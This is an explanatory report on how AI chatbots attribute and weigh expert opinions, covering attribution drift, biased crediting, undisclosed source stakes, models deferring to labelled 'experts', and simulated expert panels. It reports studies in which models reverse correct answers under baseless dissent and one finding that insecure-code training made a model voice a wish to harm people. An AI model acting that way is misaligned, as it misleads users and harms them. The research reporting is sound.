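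The Georgian public broadcaster, GPB, found a case in which Perplexity treated missing information as a denial. Asked about the Musk salute, Perplexity reported that GPB's website, 1tv.ge, had no information on the subject, then concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not given the salute. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with experts. If it finds nothing by a particular economist on the minimum wage, it can say only that it found no statement. Even that needs care, because assistants also wrongly told several broadcasters that they had no coverage of certain subjects.

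These rates describe products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, and should not be applied to current systems. Some problems were already becoming less common. In the BBC's share of the data, serious problems with opinion and fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent between December 2024 and mid-2025. The EBU (2025) said in an October 2025 press release that its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television was still citing the 2025 figures when the EBU appealed for regulation in July 2026. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University report a related March 2026 audit of how four models use and credit Canadian journalism, but it does not repeat the 2025 study.

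### How an opinion loses its holder in a summary

The Vondra case shows what happens whenever a model condenses documents. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) call this attribution drift in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, about half news articles and most of the rest legal documents. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. One researcher checked the answers sentence by sentence.

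Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Few of these statements involved invented names or numbers, so an editor who checked only those would have missed most of them. More often, the model described a document's purpose or audience without any basis, or stated somebody's opinion as fact. For example, it presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Some sentences kept part of the original attribution, in phrases like "is seen as", but didn't identify who held the view.

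Hagar and colleagues did not test why this happens, but shortening a sentence makes it easy. For example, "Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that higher minimum wages reduce employment" might be cut first to "Some economists argue that higher minimum wages reduce employment" and then to "Higher minimum wages reduce employment." Each version is grammatical and sounds like the one before, but the last can be false even when the original is true, because it depends on whether the two economists are right and not just on whether they argue this.

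The risk of losing the holder's name grows with each round of summarising. Suppose each round keeps the name nine times out of ten. If a newsletter summarises a paper, a search tool condenses the newsletter and a chatbot answers from the result, the answer will include the name about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A chatbot that answers from the paper itself skips the first two rounds.

NotebookLM had errors in 2 of its 15 answers, while each of the other tools had errors in 40 per cent. With so few answers, the gap could be due to chance, and NotebookLM's answers also showed attribution drift. Hagar and colleagues still recommend tools that tie every claim to a passage, and advise journalists to ask exactly who made a claim and whether the document argues for it or just mentions it. A developer can build in those questions by having the model extract each claim and its holder from the documents,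 then write the answer from those pairs. A final pass can flag any sentence that expresses a judgement without naming its holder.

### Uneven credit, AI-written pages and interested sources

A model may leave out an author's name even when it has the right one available, and it does so more often for some people than for others. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on quotations from thousands of authors. Because more famous authors get credit more often, the researchers matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. One dataset had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and the other had equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white authors.

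When the researchers asked directly who had written a quotation, even strong models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right only about a quarter of the time on the first dataset. All 11 models correctly identified white authors, and white men in particular, more often than other authors.

In another test, closer to what a chatbot does with search results, the researchers gave the model five quotations with their authors and asked it to summarise the context in which one of them was written. They counted how often the answer failed to name the author, which they call suppression. Suppression was widespread and, again, less common for white authors. In one example without supplied documents, GPT-5.1 left out Alice Walker's name when asked for the context of her quotation, though it named her when asked who the author was.

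The setup probably increased the number of omissions, because the models had to answer in one sentence and nobody had asked for a name. But those conditions were the same for every group, so they do not explain the gap between groups. The results concern quotations, and the gaps may differ in size for expert opinions. Still, they are a good reason not to let the model decide which experts to name. A developer can compare the names in the finished answer with the holders found during tracing, and look for a pattern in who is missing.

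A view can also have no identifiable holder because a language model wrote the page it came from. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to the search versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged about 16 per cent of the pages, and the share was highest for answers on the environment. The figure depends on the detector, and the questions were all in English and mostly suited to American users.

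Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-written text isn't always poor. But an AI-written page can be hard to attribute, because it may summarise other pages without saying whose views they are. If a named person or organisation has published the page as their own position, they are the holder, whatever software they used. Otherwise the system should look for the documents the page draws on and cite those. If it can't find them, the page is not evidence that any expert holds the view.

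A page with a clear holder can still mislead if the answer leaves out the holder's stake. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a test for this with four yes-or-no judgements, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. I is whether the source has a relationship that bears on the question, A is whether the answer adopts the source's claim, M is whether the relationship affects how a reader should take that claim, and D is whether the answer discloses it. The omission score is

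R = I × A × M × (1 − D).

Suppose a chatbot repeats the Employment Policies Institute's estimate of job losses and gives the source as "EPI". The institute has ties to the restaurant industry, which employs many low-paid workers (I = 1), the answer adopts its estimate (A = 1), and most readers would want to know about the ties (M = 1). The answer doesn't disclose them (D = 0), so R = 1 and the answer has a material omission. Adding "which has ties to the restaurant industry" changes D to 1 and R to 0. An automated check of whether the cited page supports the claim would pass both versions.

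If any of the four judgements is unknown, Zhou and colleagues leave the result unresolved. Finding no industry funding doesn't establish that a source is independent, just as a website's silence about Musk didn't establish what happened. This strict rule resolves only 16 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and unknown. A looser rule, which clears an answer as soon as one judgement rules out an omission, resolves 66. The looser rule is more practical for a chatbot, since an answer that has plainly disclosed a relationship needs no further investigation. The researchers have tried the test only on records they made up, so we can't tell from their results how often real answers leave out a stake.

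### Why "experts say" is not an attribution

Wikipedia's guidelines tell editors who quote someone, or summarise that person's position, to name the person in the sentence as well as citing the source in a footnote. Readers can then see whose position it is without opening the footnote. Without a name, Wikipedia itself appears to hold the opinion. Much the same problem arises in chatbot answers, because many readers will never open the link.

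"Experts say" fails this rule although it sounds like an attribution. Wikipedia's style guide lists it as a weasel word, along with "it is believed" and "many scholars state". The reader can't look up the experts or tell how many there are. The sentence is also nearly impossible to refute, because any two experts who hold the view would make it true. Gemini's answer to the BBC's question about bird flu went further and presented a broadcaster as a medical authority by referring to the "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities".

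The guide makes an exception for a general phrase that sums up details given elsewhere in the article or accurately reports what a good source found. For example, "Most economists on the Chicago panel agreed that a carbon tax would be the cheaper way to cut emissions" identifies a group and a poll that the reader can look up, even though it names no individual.

Editors should state uncontested facts plainly, because attributing one to a single person makes it look like that person's opinion. "According to one climate scientist, human activity is warming the planet" is accurate if the scientist said so, but it creates false balance. Editors should name people when reporting claims that informed people dispute. Names themselves also influence readers, which is another reason to use them sparingly.

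### An example: when will AI match human experts?

In November 2026, three people who follow AI closely gave dates for when it will match or overtake people. Shane Legg is a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Ege Erdil is an AI researcher, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster and essayist who interviews people in the field. A chatbot that had read a few pages about them might write:

> Experts disagree about when AI will match humans. Shane Legg expects it by 2028 and Ege Erdil by 2040, while Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is about a decade away.

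Each part of this has some basis, but the paragraph is wrong. The records show why.

| Holder | Event | Forecast | Date | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Provisionally 65% before 2028 | 25 November 2026 | A report on the website Digg |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Published 27 November 2026 | Patel's summary of a debate |
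| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Published 27 November 2026 | The same summary |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months | 13 November 2026 | Patel's own essay |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | 13 November 2026 | The same essay |

The forecasts concern different events. Legg has used "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. That is a much lower bar than outdoing every human expert, so someone could consistently accept both Legg's 65 per cent and Erdil's 20. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability as AI takes over the work of improving AI. Erdil's 2040 date is for yet another event, full automation, which Erdil thinks is as likely as not to have happened by then. The twelve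 years between 2028 and 2040 therefore don't measure a disagreement.

Patel's position in the chatbot's paragraph is out of date. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that earlier in the year the answer would probably have been "at least the better part of a decade", and describes changing position over the previous three months. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, repeated the new forecast on 24 November. The old forecast still appears in earlier essays and interviews, which a search may well return, and a model whose training text ends before November will have learned only the old one. An accurate quotation from any of those pages would misstate what Patel thinks now.

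The sources for these forecasts also differ in quality. Patel's forecast comes from Patel's own essay. Erdil's comes from the introduction to a podcast episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), so the wording is Patel's and the transcript would be a better source. Legg's comes from Digg, and a system that could find Legg's own statement should cite that instead.

All three may have a stake. Legg helped to found a company that is trying to build AGI. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, in 2025, and Patel was one of its early investors. Patel's summary is therefore an investor's account of a founder's views, though anyone can check it against the recording. A better paragraph would be:

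Forecasts of when AI will match people often concern different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance that "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, will arrive before 2028 (25 November 2026, as reported by Digg). Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel announced this on 13 November 2026, having thought until earlier that year that superintelligence would take most of a decade or longer. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that works on automating jobs, is more doubtful, giving about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These figures come from a debate summary published on 27 November 2026 by Patel,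 an early investor in Erdil's company.

Patel gave no probability for 2030, so the paragraph doesn't include one. It also leaves out the phrase "experts disagree", because three selected people can't show how the field divides, and a podcaster may not count as an expert on the question. The word "debate" could also overstate the disagreement. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of the same intelligence explosion at more than 50 per cent, but Patel reports that the two agreed on much more than expected and did not regard the difference between their probabilities as huge.

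The better paragraph is several times as long as the poor one, so a chatbot with a word limit could not use it. A shorter version should leave out one of the forecasters, because leaving out the events or the dates would bring back the poor paragraph's errors.

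## How an expert's name changes what readers and models believe

A source label is the words in an answer that identify whose opinion it is giving, such as "Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind". Readers may find the same forecast more believable with that label than without it. Researchers measure this effect by changing the label while keeping the content fixed.

A label describing who gave an answer can change a reader's mind without misleading them. Suppose specialists are right about a kind of yes-or-no question 70 per cent of the time and passers-by are right half the time. A reader who can't judge the question alone should be 70 per cent confident in a specialist's answer and learn nothing from a passer-by's, so the label is evidence of reliability. It adds only prestige if the people it describes are no more likely to be right than anyone else, or if they had no part in the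 content, as when the writing assistant Grammarly put real experts' names on generated advice. Even an informative label should count for less when the reader can check the evidence directly.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, uses an older distinction between presumed and reputed credibility. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a type of source, and reputed credibility rests on what third parties report. Most labels in the experiments below, such as "a policy expert", rely on presumed credibility and give no evidence that the particular expert is any good.

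### Citations that few people check

The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues ran the classic experiments on source credibility. In 1951, he and Walter Weiss gave students an article about atomic submarines and credited it either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across this and other topics, more readers moved towards an article's position when it was credited to a trusted source, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

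AI answers often label a source with only a numbered link. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For part of the group, the citations were web addresses picked at random from those found for other people's questions. Citations increased trust, but five did not increase it more than one did. Random citations also increased trust, though less than relevant ones.

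Participants could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Answers whose random citations participants checked scored 7.55 on average, and answers with no citations scored 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking may have removed the benefit of a random citation, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose whether to check.

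The researchers generated each answer first and then searched Google for pages that matched it. A reader who took the links for the chatbot's sources would therefore have been wrong about where every answer came from, even when the citations were relevant.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger test with 4,927 Americans, using answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions. Adding links raised trust on average, and it made no difference whether the links were all valid. But for seven of the questions, the "invalid" version replaced only one link with a bad one, and for the other two, Google's own links were already faulty. The result shows that people overlook a bad link among good ones, but not that they are indifferent to where links lead.

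The links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine topics: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. They had no clear effect on trust when the topic was gun control, immigration or climate change. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources increased trust in answers to factual or technical questions, but that people largely ignored the named sources on subjective ones. Citations may therefore have less influence in disputes about values than in disputes about evidence.

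*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on wording close to "experts say". The researchers showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. Some versions had source icons, and some of those also had a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Source and confidence indicators both had small effects on first impressions, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. On a disputed question, nobody can tell readers which answer is correct, so the first impression may last.

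In a separate survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent of 1,000 AI users said they verified answers at least some of the time. This fits the low rate of checking in Ding's experiment, since "some of the time" could mean one answer in ten. Verification seems to help. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify made them rely less on wrong ones.

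### When an expert label makes no difference

Attributing a message to an expert doesn't always make it more persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that a policy expert had written it, told others that an expert AI model had, and gave the rest no label. Most readers believed the label they saw. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The gap between the human and AI labels was about 1 point, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way.

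This seems to conflict with an experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. People in that experiment judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. However, the two experiments measured different things, and people can rate an expert's message as more persuasive without changing their own opinion any further.

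A label's effect may also depend on the quality of the argument. Gallegos and colleagues used messages full of evidence, corrected their factual errors, and had the model include expert endorsements in the text, so an "expert" label could add little. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. The fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label, and 3.35 with the label "written by human". Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

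All the comments came from people who had used AI assistance, so the differences between labels didn't indicate which comments were sound. Readers who saw the label "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner than the rest, which suggests they examined the comments less closely. These labels distinguished humans from AI, not experts from others, but an expert's name could plausibly also lead readers to examine a weak argument less closely.

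*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that argue for a policy. Labeling the chatbot as AI had almost no effect. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade gave readers a reason to be careful and did reduce persuasion, which is a further reason to disclose a source's stake.

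### Models also defer to "experts"

Models also encounter source labels, in search results and in other systems' answers. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, so every group was right about half the time and the label "experts" conveyed prestige but no greater accuracy.

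The models still followed experts more than they followed other language models. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models gave that answer 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.0 per cent when nine language models agreed on it. On moral questions the figures were 63.9 and 38.7 per cent. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

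The models had no information showing that these experts were useless, and agreement among nine real experts would usually be good evidence. Deference is harder to defend on the reading questions, because the models were given the passage and answered almost 90 per cent of the questions correctly on their own.

A stated author can also change how a model rates an opinion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, from lockdowns to the sovereignty of Taiwan. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The conditions either gave no author or attributed the statement to one, such as "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, or a particular AI model.

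With no author given, agreement was usually above 90 per cent. Crediting a statement to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and zero when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The model was judging whether the speaker ought to hold that view instead of judging the statement. None of these labels concerned expertise, but a system could make the same mistake with an economist who departs from the usual position of their school.

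### Tang and Lin: what a dissenting specialist does to accuracy

Neither experiment shows whether deferring makes a model's answers worse overall, since a model that changes its mind may be correcting an error. Tang and Lin (2026) tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. They collected 1,989 yes-or-no questions, 890 in medicine, 299 in science and 800 in law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A model answered each question once, and the researchers kept that answer fixed while asking the model to reconsider it with three separate prompts. In the first they only asked it to think again, in the second they added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and in the third they also said that this assistant specialised in the field. The dissenting assistant gave no reasons.

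Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers the model then reverses, and b the share of wrong answers it reverses. Every reversal of a right answer loses one, and with only two options every reversal of a wrong answer gains one. The change in accuracy is therefore

(1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if

b/h > a/(1 − a).

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, then reverses 5 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, it loses 45 right answers and gains 30. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 per cent, even though it was six times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. Reconsidering would raise its accuracy only if it were more than nine times as likely.

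The table gives the results when the dissenting assistant was a specialist. Tang and Lin tested the last two models later, on 250 questions and with different prompts, so those two rows aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Model | First answers right (%) | Right answers reversed (%) | Wrong answers reversed (%) | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
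| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 16.9 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7 | 10.2 | 22.6 | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | 62.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7 | 11.4 | 65.6 | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2 | 12.6 | 22.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

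All five models in the main test lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Only Claude Opus 4.8 cleared the break-even ratio, but that result rests on seven reversals, which corrected four errors and introduced three. It is safer to conclude that the model hardly ever changed its answer.

These losses come from both the disagreement and the label. Claude Sonnet 4 lost almost as many right answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed with it (22.0 per cent) as when a specialist did. Compared with anonymous dissent, the specialist label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points and Llama's by 3.8 points. The label had no clear effect on the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 or Mistral, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.4 points more accurate with it.

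The design also makes specialists seem less accurate than real ones are. The dissenting assistant always contradicted the model, so whenever the model was right, the "specialist" was wrong. Real experts disagree mostly when there are grounds for disagreement. Suppose a model and a specialist are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Each is right while the other is wrong on 9 per cent of questions, so the model is right in only half of their disagreements. Then a is 50 per cent, the ratio needed is 1, and every model in the table would pass if it kept the same reversal rates. The experiment is therefore better evidence about labels that anyone can attach than about advice from actual specialists.

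### The same argument with and without the label

In practice, people who disagree usually give reasons. In a further test, Tang and Lin gave the anonymous and specialist assistants the same two-sentence argument, so only the sentence describing the source differed. The specialist label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reverse 4.4 to 5.6 per cent more of their answers. All three became less accurate, though only GPT-4o-mini's drop was statistically significant.

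Four newer models showed a smaller effect in this test, from 1.2 to 2.4 points, with a combined estimate of 2.0. But when the dissenting assistant gave only a bare answer, the label made the newer GPT-5.6 Terra reverse 6.8 per cent more of its answers, about the same increase as for the older GPT-4o-mini.

The models also responded to wording about reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8 per cent of its answers for a specialist, 1.4 per cent for a specialist who "may be wrong", and 8.8 per cent for one who had answered similar questions correctly before. This is sensible if the description is true, but the models had no evidence for it beyond the prompt. A developer who supplies such descriptions should take them from real records.

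### An apology may not mean a changed answer

People can challenge a chatbot without citing anyone. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models 2,310 scripted challenges, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Epistemic authority here means a claim to knowledge or to the right to give advice.

The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it in 1.5 per cent. Their tone was far more accommodating, and they validated the user in 85 per cent of replies. A third of replies contained an apology, but 59 per cent of those kept the claim, so a user who reads "I apologise" as a retraction will often be wrong. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, compared with 40 per cent for a small DeepSeek model.

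When users challenged health advice, the models pointed to someone else as the authority in 57 per cent of replies, often by suggesting a doctor. That can be good advice, but a reader told to ask a doctor doesn't learn what doctors think or whether they disagree. The researchers didn't score whether the models were right to hold firm, so these figures describe only how the models behaved.

### Judging the argument before revealing the name

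One possible remedy is to have the model judge each argument without its source, as reviewers do for journals that hide authors' names. A system could remove names, titles and institutions, ask the model how well the evidence supports each argument, and save the verdict. It would then reveal who made each argument, their track record and any stake they have in the issue. The model could revise its verdict, but it would have to state what the new information changed. An editor could then compare the two verdicts to see how much the source had affected the model's judgment.

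In their closest test, Tang and Lin told models to revise an answer only if the excerpt supported the change, and kept the specialist label visible. When the dissenting assistant gave only an answer, this instruction cut harmful reversals across three models from 171 to 76, while helpful ones rose from 39 to 45. Such an instruction helps little if a model can't tell a good argument from a bad one, and it worked less well when the dissenting assistant gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4's reversals of right answers fell from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, and none of the other six models changed significantly.

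Hiding names has the same limit, because it would not have prevented most of Claude Sonnet 4's losses, which anonymous dissent also caused. A model may also identify an expert whose name has been deleted, if it recognises a well-known argument or quotation from its training text.

Withholding names at first does the most harm when the reader, or the model, can't assess the argument. In the earlier example, the specialist is right 70 per cent of the time and the passer-by half the time. If they disagree and someone finds both arguments equally convincing, knowing which one is the specialist raises that person's chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 70 per cent. This is why Goldman lets novices use credentials. Revealing the names afterwards helps only if people are willing to change a first verdict that they may have based on which argument was better written.

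Developers can therefore hide experts' names while a model weighs arguments it can check, then show the names in the finished answer. Lay readers should see the name beside the reasons, along with any evidence of the expert's reliability. Some views come without an argument, and a forecast such as "a 65 per cent chance before 2028" means very little until the reader knows who made it.

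## Simulating a panel of experts

When no poll covers a question and a search finds little, people may ask a language model to play the experts. For example, someone who wants to know how economists would judge a minimum-wage rise planned in one city might choose a labour economist who thinks employers hold wages down, another who trusts competitive markets, a specialist in statistical methods and a restaurant owner. They write a short description of each, called a persona, and give each one to the model with the question in a separate chat, so that no answer can influence another. They then compare the answers to see which reasons come up, or combine them by counting votes or averaging probabilities.

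A common shortcut is to ask in one message what five experts would say. The model then writes each later answer with the earlier ones already in the chat, and it often chooses the experts too.

### Asking "them" instead of "you"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for this practice in a post on X, which Blockchain News' *Understanding LLMs as Simulators* dates to 7 December 2025. He advised people to ask a model which group of people would be good at exploring a subject and what they would say, rather than what "you" think about it. The model has not spent years thinking about the subject and forming an opinion, and if asked for one, it answers with a personality that its post-training made likely. Asking for a group should therefore bring out more of what the model learned from its training text.

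Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit this way of thinking to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, who wrote a 2022 essay on models as simulators. The essay compares a text-predicting model to the laws of physics, which govern people with plans but have no plans of their own. Similarly, a model can continue a speech by a socialist or a libertarian without being either.

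Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, agree that models learn to play many characters, but they think there is a "you" to ask. They argue that post-training develops one character, the Assistant, with its own traits, preferences and beliefs. Someone who asks a chatbot for its opinion is asking the Assistant and can expect a fairly consistent answer. Part of their evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if the training changed the character, since a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

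Whether such a character really believes anything is a separate dispute. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's argument that it doesn't. Several models may help produce a single conversation, so Birch argues that the character does not correspond to one continuous mind. Someone reading about a disputed question can leave this open, since a chatbot's answers can favour one side whether or not the character has beliefs.

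In *AI 146 Chipping In*, Mowshowitz (2025) replied to Karpathy that the default should be to ask the AI directly, and that asking what other people would say has become less effective as models have improved. He added that "What do experts think?" is still useful to ask, but mostly when one would ask a human the same question.

For a panel, it matters most whether the Assistant's views carry over into the other characters. If they don't, and the model plays each part well, ten simulated experts should disagree about as much as ten real ones.

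### The simulated philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested this on philosophers, who disagree a great deal. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to 100 questions from Bourget and Chalmers's survey. They told the model where each philosopher worked, where and when they had earned a doctorate, and up to five specialisms and eight interests, but left out names and opinions. The model then chose answers from the survey's options.

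They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained further on philosophers' answers.

Shi and Haupt scored each answer from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", in steps of 0.25. The average variance per question was 0.062 for the philosophers, while the models ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models'. On their project page, Shi and Haupt score the questions by slightly different rules and report a ratio of 1.8 to 3.6.

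Variance is a squared measure, so it makes the gap look larger than it is on the original scale. In standard deviations, real philosophers' answers were typically about one step from the average answer, and simulated philosophers' answers were between 0.65 and 0.83 of a step from it. The difference was moderate on average but extreme on some questions, including ten on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's simulated philosophers all gave the same answer.

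The models also exaggerated the links between what philosophers study and what they believe. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason (reasoning about what to do). In the models' answers, the average gap was 68.9 points. GPT-5.1 nearly always gave specialists in the philosophy of biology the "biological" view of personal identity, that being the same person means being the same living organism, and seldom gave it to anyone else. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Among the 277 real philosophers, the strongest correlation between any background detail and any opinion was 0.57, and Shi and Haupt put the strongest in the full survey at 0.29. They suspect that the models rely on associations between words, such as "biology" and "biological".

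Some strong links between specialty and belief were accurate. In the full survey, 77.8 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, far more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that pattern. The evidence on biology is weaker. The sample of real philosophers had fewer than five biology specialists, so the comparison could have missed a link that exists, although the full survey reports no significant one either.

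Accuracy varied widely by subject. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.11 on whether other minds exist, which hardly any philosopher doubts, and 0.49 on immortality. Answering "agnostic" for every philosopher would give an error of at most 0.5, so the personas added almost nothing on immortality. The models also did badly on arguments for God's existence, politics and capital punishment, so a panel is least useful on the kinds of questions where people most want to know how experts divide.

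Shi and Haupt then tried to fix the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer philosophers' real answers to the opposite answers, using 3,434 such pairs. This brought the overall pattern of correlations between questions closer to the human one and reduced one measure of the mismatch by 60 per cent. But it did not restore the missing variety. The model's variance instead fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher gave the same answer.

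They suggest that there may have been too few examples, or that the method teaches the model a single "correct" position on each question. The second could happen if, for example, 70 of 100 philosophers accept a view and nothing in the profiles distinguishes the other 30. Training that rewards each philosopher's real answer over its opposite can then push the model towards predicting that all 100 accept it.

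### Missing answers and fixed settings

In this comparison, 80.9 per cent of the philosophers' answers are missing. Shi and Haupt assume that people skipped questions they had not thought much about, whatever position they would have taken. But people with firm opinions may be more likely to answer. If so, the survey answers exaggerate how much philosophers disagree, and part of the gap between humans and models would disappear if everyone responded. The models answered between 36 and 70 per cent of the questions, so the human and simulated figures for a question often come from different sets of people. The sample also overrepresents philosophers in North America.

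The other main limit is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Shi and Haupt set it to zero, so the model always gave its most probable answer. Suppose a model estimates that a philosopher with a certain profile has a 60 per cent chance of being a physicalist, someone who thinks the mind is entirely physical. At temperature zero, the model would label all 100 philosophers with that profile physicalists, though its estimate implies about 60. This setting alone could account for some of the lost variety, but Shi and Haupt leave that question for later work.

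Restoring the randomness probably wouldn't be enough. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) left six models at their default settings and still found too little variety in their answers. They surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, and had each model play six matching personas ten times each. The professionals often contradicted one another, while the models tended towards moderate answers that followed general best practice. Six people are too few to show how a profession divides, so this is supporting evidence at most.

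Giarimpampa and colleagues also compared the models' answers with published surveys of security staff from 2017 to 2025. Although the prompts specified the year, the simulated answers hardly changed from year to year and did not follow the changes in the survey answers. A simulated panel may therefore fail to show that experts' views have changed.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers an explanation for the bunching. A post-trained model may be able to state that a group splits 60 to 40 but fail to reproduce that split when it answers for one member at a time. Asking for the whole split at once avoids this problem, but it only helps if the model's estimate of the split is right. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared the two approaches using the World Values Survey, an international survey of public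 opinion. Both produced less variety than the human answers on every question, and simulating people one at a time kept only about 24 per cent of the human variance.

### The finance chiefs' own records

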